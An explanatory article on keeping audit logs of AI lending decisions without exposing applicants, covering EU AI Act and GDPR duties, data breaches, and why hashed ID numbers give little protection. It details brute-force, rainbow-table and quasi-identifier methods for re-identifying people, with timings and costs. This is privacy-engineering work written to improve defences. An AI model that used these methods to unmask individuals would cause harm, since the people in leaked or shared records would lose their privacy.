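# Auditing AI decisions about people without exposing their personal data

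## Why an auditable record of a decision is also a privacy risk

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that a member of staff then signs. Those people may want to contest the result, and regulators may want to know whether the system treats people lawfully. Both need evidence of what happened, usually a decision record. This is the stored data about one automated decision, consisting of who it concerned, the system's input, the model version, the output and the reason the organisation gave. The decider is the organisation that uses the AI system and keeps these records. An auditor is anyone who checks the decisions from outside the decider's control, and a regulator is an auditor with legal powers.

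A useful record of a decision nearly always contains personal data. It needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct why a person was refused, and the same detail lets a thief or a nosy employee learn what that person earns and where they live. Cryptographers and statisticians have built tools that let an auditor confirm a fact about a record without reading all of it. How well these tools work depends heavily on which fact the auditor needs to confirm.

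### One lender, 100,000 applications

Suppose a lender's AI system decided 100,000 loan applications in a year. For each one, the lender stores the applicant's nine-digit national ID number, date of birth, postcode and income, a free-text note, the model version, the model's score, the decision and the reason. Most of these fields are routine, but a branch employee can type anything into the note, including that the applicant has just left hospital.

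Four parties have a stake in the file. The applicant knows their own details and has a letter stating the outcome. The lender sees everything and keeps the evidence on which it will be audited. If the file makes the lender look bad, the lender has both the motive and the means to edit it. The auditor wants answers about the lender and has no interest in individual applicants. Outsiders should learn nothing, though some already hold lists of names and ID numbers from earlier thefts.

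An audit of this lender may ask any of four questions:

1. Is the record unaltered since the lender made it?
2. Is every decision in the log?
3. Did the stated model produce this output from these inputs?
4. Are outcomes lawful across groups?

People tend to run these together under the word "auditable", but they call for quite different data.

| Question | Fields of the record that the check uses | What the check needs from elsewhere |
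|---|---|---|
| Unaltered? | All of them, character for character, though no human has to read them | A fingerprint of the original, out of the lender's reach |
| Every decision in the log? | Anything that ties a record to an application; here, the ID number | An independent list or count of applications |
| Stated model, stated inputs? | Model version, score, decision, and every input the model reads (income, postcode, perhaps the note); the reason, if the model generates it | The model itself |
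| Lawful across groups? | The decision, for all 100,000 applicants | Each applicant's group, such as sex or ethnicity, which this record lacks |

The ID number is the most dangerous field in the file, but it is barely needed here. Only the second question involves looking anyone up by ID number, and a random receipt number would work just as well. The fourth question has the opposite problem, because answering it requires sensitive data that the lender never collected.

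Answering one question well does not answer the others. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) makes this point about tamper-evident logs, which are built so that later changes show. Suppose an auditor asks whether a human could have stepped in before a decision took effect. Even a flawless log, if it records only events and times, shows that the decision went out but not whether the reviewer had the authority and time to stop it. Janssen argues this case by case and has published a plan for an experiment with expert panels, but no results so far. The argument covers findings about particular events. It does not cover fairness and non-discrimination, which are properties of many decisions taken together, so the fourth question needs its own methods.

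The third question gets harder when the lender did not build the model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hiring system that relies on another company's general-purpose model. They found that such a firm may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies with the law. Our lender could face the same problem. If its supplier changes the model without notice, the "model version" field may not identify the model that was actually used, even though the lender filled it in in good faith.

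### What the law makes the lender keep, and what it makes the lender delete

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Our lender is a deployer, and also a provider if it built the model in-house.

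*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the systems in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when they use such a system to make decisions about them, so applicants at least know there is a system to ask about.

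None of this specifies which fields the lender must store. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit, so the nine fields in the example are the lender's own choice. Another lender could log only a timestamp, an ID number and a score and believe that was enough. An auditor could not re-run any decision from that log, but someone could still steal the ID numbers.

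The text of Article 12 does not require tamper-evidence either. That idea comes from auditing practice. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a catalogue of concrete checks, one of which is that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions and decisions. The paper cites a manual from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, for this check.

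The logging duties do not bind the lender yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems of Annex III, including those for credit. For AI inside products that fall under EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) stresses that the underlying obligations have not changed and that firms will need the time.

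A larger gap than the delay is that the duties apply to a system already in use before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley (2026), another law firm, reads this as applying to a type and model of system, so further units of an old model can go on sale without new obligations as long as the design stays materially the same. A lender could put its scoring model into service in November 2027, leave the design alone, and stay outside the logging rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities, such as a benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Much will depend on how much retraining counts as a significant change.

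The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), already limits what the lender may keep in its file. Under Article 5, the lender must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and may not reuse them in ways that clash with those purposes. It may hold only the data those purposes require (data minimisation), and only for as long as they require it (storage limitation). The lender must be able to justify each field of the record under these rules, and the possibility that an auditor might want it one day is a weak justification.

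Article 17 adds a right to erasure. Under the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation*, which carries the same right, people can have their data erased without undue delay once the data are no longer necessary for the purpose they were collected for. An applicant whom the lender refused in March might well think this applies to their file by April. The lender can point to two of the exceptions that Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists. The right does not apply where someone needs the data to comply with a legal obligation, or to bring or defend a legal claim.

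But Article 5 of the GDPR also has an accountability principle, under which whoever controls the data must "be able to demonstrate" compliance, as the University of Glasgow's *GDPR Principles* sets out. The lender can hardly demonstrate anything about a refusal after deleting the record of it.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. But the right to erasure in data protection law has an exception for legal obligations, and the six-month minimum will be one of them, so the two rules are nearly circular. In practice, advisers treat six months as the floor. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, calls it a baseline for retention schedules. There is no comparable baseline after six months, when a loan may still be running and a complaint may still arrive.

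Official guidance on the overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR has been slow. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS, the EU's two data protection bodies, wrote that joint guidelines with the Commission would come out that year. In June *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still said the first draft "could come soon". For now the rules favour deletion, because a lender that deletes records early breaks no AI Act logging duty before December 2027, while one that keeps them unnecessarily may already be in breach of the GDPR.

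### Two leaks of loan data

In September 2025 the American lender Prosper announced that someone had gained access to its systems. *Prosper Data Breach*, an entry on Have I Been Pwned, a public service that tracks stolen data, reports the theft of 17.6 million email addresses, along with names, home addresses, dates of birth, government ID numbers, income levels, employment status and credit status. Prosper had confirmed only the theft of Social Security numbers when SecurityWeek covered the case, so the longer list is based on Have I Been Pwned's copy of the database. The victims included applicants as well as customers.

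That list overlaps closely with the invented lender's record, since both include ID number, date of birth, address and income. Neither account mentions model scores, reasons for refusal or staff notes, which are the parts AI law focuses on. The case is good evidence that the inputs to lending decisions get stolen in bulk, but it doesn't show whether the outputs do too.

The second leak is more relevant to audits because the thief got in through a partner. 700Credit, a Michigan company, runs credit checks for car dealers. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Nessel Urges Consumers to Protect Their Personal Information Following 700Credit Data Breach* (2025), the thief took the names, addresses, Social Security numbers and dates of birth of nearly 6 million people, which the company had collected from dealers between May and October 2025.

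According to American Banker's *How hackers stole vendor data on 6 million car buyers*, an attacker broke into a small firm in July that had permission to look up consumers on 700Credit's system. The firm's communication logs exposed working credentials and showed how its software connected to 700Credit's servers. On 25 October the attacker used the credentials to send millions of requests, each with a guessed consumer reference number, some in sequence and some random. 700Credit's system never checked whether a reference number belonged to the account requesting it. 700Credit's staff took an hour and a half to notice and shut the connection, by which time the attacker had taken about a fifth of the data. 700Credit had encrypted its data, but the attacker also had the decryption key that the small firm needed for its access.

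An auditor with standing access to the lender's full file would be in much the same position as that small firm. The partner was meant only to view the consumer data, not to store them, and the logs gave the attacker the way in. Each additional party who can open the records gives attackers another place to break in, however honest that party is.

### Hashes and entropy

An obvious precaution is to replace the ID number in the log with a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of some data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, whether one letter or an entire archive, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3, and the remaining characters look just as unrelated. The same input gives the same result on any computer. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its hash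 except to guess the input, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match.

A hash is a very good way to check whether a record has changed since the decision. The lender hashes each record on the day of the decision and gives the hash to someone else. If an employee later changes a single digit of the income, the record's new hash will not match the old one, and the person holding the old hash can detect the mismatch without seeing any personal data.

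When a hash is used to hide an ID number, it is a weakness that the same input always gives the same hash, because someone can hash one guess after another until the result matches. Whether this matters depends on how many possible values there are to guess, which is measured by entropy. If a value is equally likely to be any one of N possibilities, its entropy in bits is log₂ N, the number of times you must double 1 to reach N. A coin toss has two possible results, so it has one bit of entropy. One of eight equally likely values has three bits, and three well-chosen yes-or-no questions will identify it. Each extra bit doubles the number of values a guesser may have to try.

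In the lender's file, a nine-digit number has a billion possible values, or about 29.9 bits (log₂ 1,000,000,000). A date of birth for someone aged 18 to 90 is one of roughly 26,700 dates, or 14.7 bits. The decision to approve or refuse has at most one bit. By comparison, a random 128-bit value has about 340 billion billion billion billion possibilities, too many for any computer to try.

These figures are upper limits, because real values are seldom equally likely. Some birth years are more common among borrowers than others, and a country may never issue certain ID numbers, so someone guessing can try the likely values first and finish sooner. Hashing the values doesn't raise these limits. The hash of an ID number is 256 bits long and looks random, but only a billion different hashes can occur, so a computer can list them all.

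## Recovering people from hashed identifiers

Suppose someone gets hold of the lender's log, in which a SHA-256 hash stands in place of each ID number. They can recover the numbers without finding any flaw in SHA-256:

1. List every possible ID number, from 000000000 to 999999999.
2. Hash each one. SHA-256 is public, and most programming languages include it.
3. Look for each result among the hashes in the log.

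An attacker can recover hashed ID numbers by hashing every possible number and looking for each result in the log. A match reveals that applicant's ID number. (Two inputs could in theory share a hash, but nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256.) If ID numbers had three digits, anyone could do this in a spreadsheet with 1,000 rows. The same method works for nine digits, with a billion values to try. One pass through them is enough for the whole file, because the computer can compare each result with all 100,000 hashes at once. Trying every value like this is a brute-force attack. A dictionary attack does the same with a list of likely values.

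The ID number's 30 bits of entropy are far too few to stop this. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation*, put the very minimum at 112 bits, which is about 5 × 10³³ equally likely inputs. For the speed of guessing, there is a test from April 2026 by the security firm Specops. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. It beat AI chips that cost many times more. At that speed:

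- Nine-digit ID number: 10⁹ ÷ (2.77 × 10¹⁰ per second) ≈ 0.04 seconds
- 112-bit random value: 5.2 × 10³³ ÷ (2.77 × 10¹⁰ per second) ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ seconds, or about 6 million billion years

Culnane and his co-authors were responding to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which had said that reversing a hash would take significant effort and tools that its research environment lacked. They pointed out that R, a common statistics package, can compute hashes. The Office's hashes were still protected from this attack, because it had mixed a secret key into them.

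### 118 billion phone numbers

The 0.04 seconds comes from a benchmark, and real searches run slower. Hagen, Weinert and colleagues measured how much slower in *All the Numbers are US*, using mobile phone numbers. A messaging app compares your address book with its list of users to find which of your contacts use it. To do this, Signal's app sent the contacts' numbers to the server as hashes. The team took the position of someone who holds those hashes, such as the company, a dishonest administrator or an intruder.

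The researchers first narrowed the list of phone numbers to guess from. National numbering plans allow about 52 trillion phone numbers, of which 758 billion are mobile numbers. A Google library that checks number formats cut the mobile numbers to 353 billion. The researchers then tried to register one number from each remaining prefix with WhatsApp and dropped the prefixes it rejected, which left 118 billion numbers, or about 37 bits. They tested three ways to reverse hashes of these numbers made with SHA-1, an older relative of SHA-256.

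The simplest method is to hash every number in advance and store the results in a table sorted by hash, which makes each later query a quick lookup. However, the table can be too large for memory. One machine with 630 GB of memory could hold only 8 billion of the 118 billion entries.

Brute force stores nothing, but it repeats the whole search for every new batch of hashes. The team's two graphics cards had a theoretical speed of 9.5 billion hashes a second, enough to cover the list in under 13 seconds, but the search took 15.3 hours. The free cracking program the team used treats each prefix as a separate job, and many prefixes cover only 10,000 numbers, so the cards were idle most of the time.

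A rainbow table is a compromise between the two. An attacker hashes a phone number, uses a fixed rule to turn the hash into another phone number, and repeats this for 1,000 steps, storing only the first and last entries of the chain. To reverse a hash, the attacker alternates between the same rule and the hash function until reaching a stored end point, then rebuilds that chain from its start. The original phone number is the one just before the hash. The team improved the method with a rule that always produces a valid mobile number, so the chains waste no space on numbers that cannot exist.

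| Method | Storage | Preparation | Time per hash, in bulk | Share of numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lookup table | 3.3 TB for all numbers | 13 hours | 0.1 milliseconds | Every number in the table (6.8% of the list in the test) |
| Brute force | None | None | 57 milliseconds | All |
| Rainbow table | 24 GB | 24.5 hours | 52 milliseconds | More than 99.99% |

Brute force is about as fast as the rainbow table, at 57 milliseconds per hash, only when the attacker has a million hashes to reverse together. With 10,000 hashes, brute force still takes 15.3 hours, while the rainbow table needs under nine minutes. The table fits on a memory stick, and the team built it on a desktop computer. They estimate that an ordinary rainbow table for all numbers of 7 to 15 digits would have taken 230 TB and 26 years.

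Recovering the lender's ID numbers would require few of these techniques. The numbers form one unbroken range, so the program would not have to switch between prefixes. Even at 1 per cent of the benchmark speed, a billion guesses would take under four seconds, so there is little reason to build a table.

Lists of guesses also get better with time. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) narrowed the plausible mobile numbers in 245 countries to 63 billion. They then checked each one against WhatsApp's servers, at over 100 million numbers an hour, and found 3.5 billion accounts. WhatsApp has since added a limit on queries. The attack involved no hashes, and any service that tells people whether a number is on its list is open to the same guessing. That would include a web page where the lender's applicants type in an ID number to see whether the log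 has their decision.

### What the layout of an ID number gives away

Few national ID numbers are random, and any pattern in them reduces the number of guesses needed to recover one. Sweeney and Yoo, in *De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data*, studied 23,163 encrypted ID numbers from the prescription records of South Koreans who had died. South Koreans use these numbers with banks, tax offices and doctors. IMS Health, a data company sued for collecting similar records on millions of living patients, maintained that nobody could decrypt the numbers by reasonable means.

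Whoever prepared the file had replaced each digit with a letter, using one set of replacements for odd positions and another for even ones. The experiment is a good test of how much the layout reveals, but it doesn't test hashing, because this substitution is a much weaker disguise than a hash.

The number has 13 digits. Six give the date of birth, one gives the sex and century, four give the place of birth, and one separates people who would otherwise share a number. The last is a check digit for catching typing errors. To compute it, multiply the first twelve digits by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn and add the products. Divide the sum by 11, subtract the remainder from 11, and keep the last digit of the result. Sweeney and Yoo give the example of a man born in Seoul on 4 May 1964, with the number 640504-1024014. The sum is 106, the remainder is 7, and 11 − 7 = 4, the final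 digit.

In their first experiment, they reasoned by hand, using a spreadsheet to count letters. A month starts with 0 or 1, and only the letters j and a appeared in that position. Nine letters followed j and three followed a. Nine months start with 0 and three start with 1, so j was 0 and a was 1. Days revealed more letters, since a day that starts with 3 can only be 30 or 31, and the 30th occurs more often. The digit that separates people with otherwise identical numbers is usually 1, less often 2, and so on, so sorting its letters by frequency was enough to decode them. The check-digit formula supplied the last five letters. The decoded check digits were right for 23,161 of the 23,163 numbers. One of the two exceptions was a foreign resident's number, which follows different rules, and the other looked like an error in the data.

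The second experiment ignored dates and frequencies and broke the code using only the check digit, which is there to help clerks. A computer searched for replacements that made the check digit come out right in every number. At the fourth step, the candidates fell from 10,739 to 11. Ten survived to the end, but only one used all the digits, and it matched the key that the two researchers had already worked out by hand.

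The layout would also help someone guess numbers protected by a proper hash. Thirteen digits allow 10¹³ strings, or 43 bits. But a century of birthdays, two sexes, 10,000 place codes and ten values of the separating digit make only about 7.3 billion numbers, or 33 bits. The check digit adds nothing because the other digits determine it. The RTX 5090 would try them all in about a quarter of a second. If the record also shows the date of birth and sex, only 100,000 possibilities remain.

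Sweeney and Yoo suggest that random ID numbers, with no birth date or check digit, would have made their work much harder. That is true of letter codes, but hashing a random nine-digit number gives little protection because there are only a billion possible values. The number would need 34 digits to reach 112 bits. Sweeney had earlier hashed every possible US Social Security number in seconds and kept the results as a lookup table.

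### The Australian health release

In August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, covering 1984 to 2014. The file had no names, and the department had encrypted the ID numbers of patients and of suppliers, such as doctors and midwives. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) report in *Health Data in an Open World* that the department's description of its method made them suspect it had used a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows a fixed rule. They guessed the rule, reversed it and recovered the suppliers' IDs. They told the department in September, and it took the data offline. People on Twitter had been discussing the same weakness for weeks.

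According to the paper, any standard encryption method would have avoided this, but encryption wasn't necessary because a random number for each person would have worked. The lender could use the random receipt number in the same way. A random number isn't calculated from the ID number, so no one can recover the ID by testing guesses against it, although someone still has to keep the list that connects the two.

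Hiding the IDs properly would have protected the suppliers but not all of the patients. By December 2016 the same researchers had found patients without decrypting anything, by searching the bills for histories that matched births, sports injuries and operations reported in news stories and on Wikipedia. Of 43 searches, 7 matched exactly one patient. Some of those matches may be the wrong person, since most Australians were not in the file and a stranger can have a similar history. The department had shifted every date by up to two weeks to prevent this sort of search, but more than 55,000 mothers still had a pattern of childbirth dates that was unique in the file. Shifting dates by up to 90 days would have left over 9,000 mothers with unique patterns and ruined the data for much research on pregnancy.

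### Salts and slow hashes

The usual repair for a guessable hash is a salt, a random value that the lender mixes into the hash and stores beside the result. If each record has its own salt, a precomputed table is useless because the same ID number gives a different hash in every record. But a thief who copies the log also gets the salts. For each record, the thief can hash the billion ID numbers with its salt and find the match in 0.04 seconds, so one card can process all 100,000 records in about an hour.

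Some organisations use a single secret salt for everyone. Ali and Dyo (2020), in *Practical Hash-Based Anonymity for MAC Addresses*, point out that such a salt is really a key. MAC addresses are the hardware addresses that identify Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices. In 2019 Transport for London said it would collect them from passengers' phones, hashed with a salt, to see how people moved through stations. To follow a phone, the system must give it the same hash each time, so it has to reuse the salt, and anyone who learns the salt can reverse every hash made with it. Without a secret, hashed MAC addresses are about as easy to recover as hashed phone numbers. Ali and Dyo cite an experiment by Marx and others that reversed all 1 million SHA-256 hashes of MAC addresses in 13 minutes and 22 seconds.

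A slow hash makes each guess take longer. If one guess takes 0.1 seconds, a billion guesses take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, on one processor core, but under three hours on 10,000 cores. The lender computes the hash only once per record, so this precaution adds little work. However, it only multiplies the attacker's computing time by a fixed factor, which the attacker can offset by renting more machines.

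Hive Systems' *Are Your Passwords in the Green?* (2026) reports that 16 RTX 5090 cards, rented for about $8.54 an hour in total, made 138,675 guesses a second against bcrypt, a slow hash that many websites use for passwords. At that rate, a billion guesses take two hours and cost about $17. The table shows the maximum cost of recovering all 100,000 of the lender's ID numbers, assuming the attacker has to try every possible number.

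| What the lender stores | Equipment | Time for the whole file | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash, no salt | 1 card | 0.04 seconds | Practically nothing |
| SHA-256 hash, a salt for each record | 1 card | 1 hour | Under $1 |
| bcrypt hash, one salt that the attacker knows | 16 cards | 2 hours | $17 |
| bcrypt hash, a salt for each record | 16 cards | 23 years | $1.7 million |

The last row shows real protection against someone who wants the whole file and knows nothing else. Each person in the file is much less protected, because someone looking for a single record, such as a journalist seeking a politician's loan refusal, pays at most $17.

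A thief who already has a list of people can identify applicants even faster. The 700Credit thief took the Social Security numbers and dates of birth of nearly 6 million people. If someone has a similar list for the lender's country, and the log shows each applicant's date of birth, they need to test only the roughly 225 people on the list born on the same date. That takes less than two thousandths of a second per applicant, even against bcrypt, and under three minutes for all 100,000 records. It works only for applicants who are on the list, but after a few large leaks that could be many of them.

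A slow hash also has to resist cracking for as long as the log exists, and a loan may run for decades. Hive Systems finds that the time to crack a given password has been falling by a fifth to a quarter each year. This year's drop came from renting 16 graphics cards instead of 12, so it reflects a bigger budget more than faster cards. Whatever speeds up cracking, the lender cannot strengthen the hashes in copies that a thief already has.

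Ali and Dyo propose using a slow hash and also storing only the first part of each hash, so that many identifiers share one value. They calculate that 24 bits can hold up to 168,617 device addresses with fewer than 1 per cent of them colliding. With 24 bits, the lender could still tell nearly all its applicants apart, while about 60 possible ID numbers would fit each stored value. This is useful for counting phones in a station, but in a loan file, someone with a list of ID numbers and birthdays could nearly always use the date of birth beside the hash to tell which of the 60 was right.

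A hash resists guessing only if it includes a secret the attacker lacks, such as the key in a keyed hash or the nonce (a secret random value) in a commitment. The hash of a complete record also needs a secret, because someone who knew everything in the record except the decision could hash it with "approved" and with "refused" and see which version matched.

### The Federal Trade Commission on hashing

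In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, write that data are anonymous only if nobody can ever link them back to a person, and that companies should not claim or act as if hashing achieves this. The title refers to a 2012 post by Ed Felten, then the agency's chief technologist, who wrote that reversing a hashed Social Security number would take less time than getting a cup of coffee, which the 2024 post reduces to seconds.

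The post relies on two cases in which nobody had to try a billion numbers. Nomi tracked shoppers in stores by the hardware addresses of their phones, which it hashed before storing. The FTC's 2015 complaint described the result as "still a persistent unique identifier", because a phone that always gives the same hash is easy to recognise on its next visit. The charges that Nomi settled concerned misleading statements about how shoppers could opt out, so the case is a weaker precedent on hashing than the quotation suggests. But the lender's log would have the same defect. If a person applied three times, the same hash would appear three times, showing that one person had made all three applications.

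BetterHelp, an online counselling service, shared its users' email addresses with Facebook and other advertising companies. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that the FTC acknowledged the company had hashed the addresses first. But the platforms could link the hashes to their own user accounts. Facebook, for example, has its users' email addresses, so it can hash them and look for matches. According to Akerman, another law firm, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook over 7 million people's addresses between 2017 and 2018, and that Facebook matched more than 4 million of them to accounts. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle, and the FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising.

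The FTC has changed chairman since the 2024 post, but its orders this year take the same position. In January 2026 it finalised an order against General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar over drivers' data, with some terms that last 20 years (Parker Poe, 2026). Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, data linked to a vehicle's identification number, or to a substitute that can be linked back to it, do not count as de-identified. A hash of the vehicle number that someone can reverse by guessing seems to be such a substitute, although the definition does not mention hashing. In June the agency settled with the data broker Kochava. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) treats device IDs and other persistent identifiers as protected information, and forbids the company to misrepresent how far its location data are de-identified.

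These orders bind only the companies they name, and the 2024 post is staff guidance, not a rule. In the post, staff also accept that hash functions have valid security uses. The agency objects to calling hashed data anonymous, so an American lender would take a legal risk if it gave an outside auditor a log of hashed Social Security numbers and told its customers that the log was anonymous.

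## Keyed hashes, and what still identifies a person

A keyed hash takes a secret key as well as the ID number, and gives a different result under every key. The usual construction is HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), which uses an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256. The lender draws a key of 256 random bits once, keeps it secret, and for each applicant computes

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

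H is SHA-256, m is the ID number, and K is the key, padded with zeros to 512 bits. The sign ‖ joins two strings end to end, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ. The strings ipad and opad are fixed and public, and combining K with each of them gives two keys. The lender's software hashes one key together with the ID number, then hashes the other key together with the result. The output is the applicant's pseudonym in the log.

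Hashing the key and the ID number together once would almost be enough. However, SHA-256 processes its input in blocks, and its output is its internal state after the last block. Anyone who sees the hash of a key followed by a message can continue from that state and compute the correct hash of a longer message without knowing the key. The outer hash prevents this. The attack is of little use against ID numbers, which always have nine digits, but the lender may well use the same code to protect whole records, where it would matter.

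Someone who steals the log can still list all billion ID numbers, but without the key they can't work out each number's pseudonym to compare with the log. Guessing the key would take more than 10⁵⁹ years at the speed of the RTX 5090.

That figure assumes a random key. Suppose an employee chose "Lender2026" instead, and an applicant gets a copy of the log. The applicant finds their own row by its date of birth and income, then tries likely keys until one turns their ID number into the pseudonym in that row. With that key, they can test guesses of other applicants' ID numbers.

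If a thief gets the key, the protection is gone. Each guess takes about two hashes instead of one, so the thief can try every possible ID number in less than a tenth of a second. As with slow hashes, the lender can't repair a copy that has already leaked, and changing the key protects only rows added later.

The lender needs the key every time it logs a decision, so it can't keep the key offline. A common solution is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes HMACs and never releases the key. A thief who breaks into the lender's systems may still be able to send ID numbers to the device and read the HMACs it returns. At 1,000 requests a second, a billion guesses take under 12 days, so the lender also has to cap the number of requests and have someone watch for bursts. 700Credit's staff took an hour and a half to notice millions of guessed reference numbers.

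### Who holds the key

The lender knows the ID number when it takes the application, no matter who holds the key. Custody of the key matters later, when the lender has deleted the ID numbers or others have copies of the log.

| Key holder | Who can test guesses | How the lender gets a pseudonym | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | The lender, and anyone who breaks into it | Computes it | The key and the log are often in the same building |
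| Regulator | The regulator | Sends it each ID number | The regulator receives a running list of everyone who asks for a loan |
| Third party | The third party | Sends it each ID number | As with the regulator, but with a commercial firm |
| Lender and third party, one key each | Nobody alone | Computes half, sends the result for the other half | If either loses its key, nobody can look up old records |

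In the split arrangement, the lender holds a key K₁ and the third party a key K₂, and the pseudonym is HMAC(K₂, HMAC(K₁, ID)). The lender computes the inner part and sends it to the third party, which applies K₂ and returns the result. The third party sees only values that look random, and it can't test guesses against them without K₁. A thief who takes the log and K₁ can't test guesses either, unless the third party answers a billion requests. The arrangement adds only one request per application, and it is probably the best of the four for a lender that can find a trustworthy partner. It does not stop the lender from secretly keeping its own list of ID numbers and pseudonyms.

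Under every arrangement, someone without the key cannot check that a pseudonym belongs to a particular person. If an applicant complains to an auditor who lacks the key, the auditor has to ask a key holder which row is the applicant's. If only the lender holds the key, it could point to the wrong row or falsely report that there is none.

The lender must also decide how long to use each key. Suppose a woman applies in March and September 2026 and again in February 2027. With one permanent key, all three rows have the same pseudonym, just as they would with a plain hash. If the lender draws a new key every January, the first two rows still match, but the third has a different pseudonym and appears to belong to someone else. A thief who steals this year's key learns nothing from it about last year's rows.

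If the key changes each year, the auditor can't tell whether the lender refuses the same people year after year, and someone who applies every year counts as several people. The lender also has to keep each old key for as long as it may need to look up old rows by ID number.

A simpler variant uses a single key. The lender computes HMAC(K, "2027" ‖ ID) and changes the label each year. Only key holders can link a person's pseudonyms across years, but anyone who steals the key can compute the pseudonyms for every year. Labels can also separate auditors. If auditor A gets pseudonyms made with the label "A" and auditor B gets pseudonyms made with "B", the two can't use them to join their copies.

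They may not need the pseudonyms, though. The woman's date of birth is the same in 2027 as in 2026, and her postcode probably is too.

### Date of birth, postcode and income

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney learned that Massachusetts was about to share its state employees' medical records with names and addresses removed, but with date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code left in. Sweeney recalls in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* that 365 birthdays times 2 sexes times 78 years gives 56,940 combinations, while an average ZIP code has only about 25,000 people. For $20 she bought the list of 54,805 registered voters in Cambridge, where the governor, William Weld, lived. Weld was the only voter on the list with his combination, and only one medical record matched it.

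If people fell evenly across the 56,940 combinations, the chance that nobody else in a ZIP code of 25,000 shared yours would be (1 − 1/56,940)²⁴⁹⁹⁹, or about 64 per cent. In a ZIP code of 5,000 it would be 92 per cent. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Sweeney's later estimate of 87 per cent for the whole United States. The rough calculation gives a lower figure for an average ZIP code, so it is safer to read 87 per cent as "most people" than as a precise rate.

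The lender's log doesn't record sex, but it does record postcode and date of birth. In a postcode with 20,000 adults, about 47 per cent would share their date of birth with no other adult there. Anyone who also knew the adults' incomes could tell most of the rest apart, and the data stolen from Prosper included income levels along with birth dates and addresses.

As with the Australian patients, a unique match in the file can still be the wrong person, since someone else in the postcode may have the same birthday but never have applied. A thief with a voter list can't tell which of the two applied, but a neighbour who knows which of them wanted a loan can.

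Sweeney later measured how far this kind of half-knowledge goes. Washington State sold a file of every hospital stay in the state for $50. The 2011 edition had 648,384 stays with 88 fields each, including ZIP code, age in years and months, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses, and no names. She searched a newspaper archive for that year's stories about people in hospital, most of them hurt in road accidents or assaults, and found 81 people who had gone to hospitals in the state. Then she did the following:

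1. She looked up each person in a commercial public-records service to get their date of birth and ZIP code.
2. She turned the story into the file's codes, so that a car crash became any diagnosis beginning E81 or E82.
3. She used the discharge month and the length of stay to work out when each patient could have arrived.
4. A program looked for records that fitted everything, and if it found none, it tried again with one or two details left out. She counted a match only if exactly one record fitted.

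The program matched 35 of the 81 people, or 43 per cent. Ten more fitted two records, 11 fitted three or more, and 25 fitted none. A reporter tried to phone 14 of the matched patients and reached eight, who all confirmed that the record was theirs. According to the abstract, an independent third party verified every match. The eight calls don't establish that, but nothing suggests that any match was wrong. Sweeney also hired a temporary worker with no technical training and gave her five people the program had missed when matching on the full details. She found all five in two days.

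Ten of the 35 records mentioned conditions such as venereal disease, drug dependency or alcohol use, mostly in people whom newspapers had reported as crash victims. Washington State has since required a review for access to the full set of fields, and it sells a redacted version to anyone who signs an agreement.

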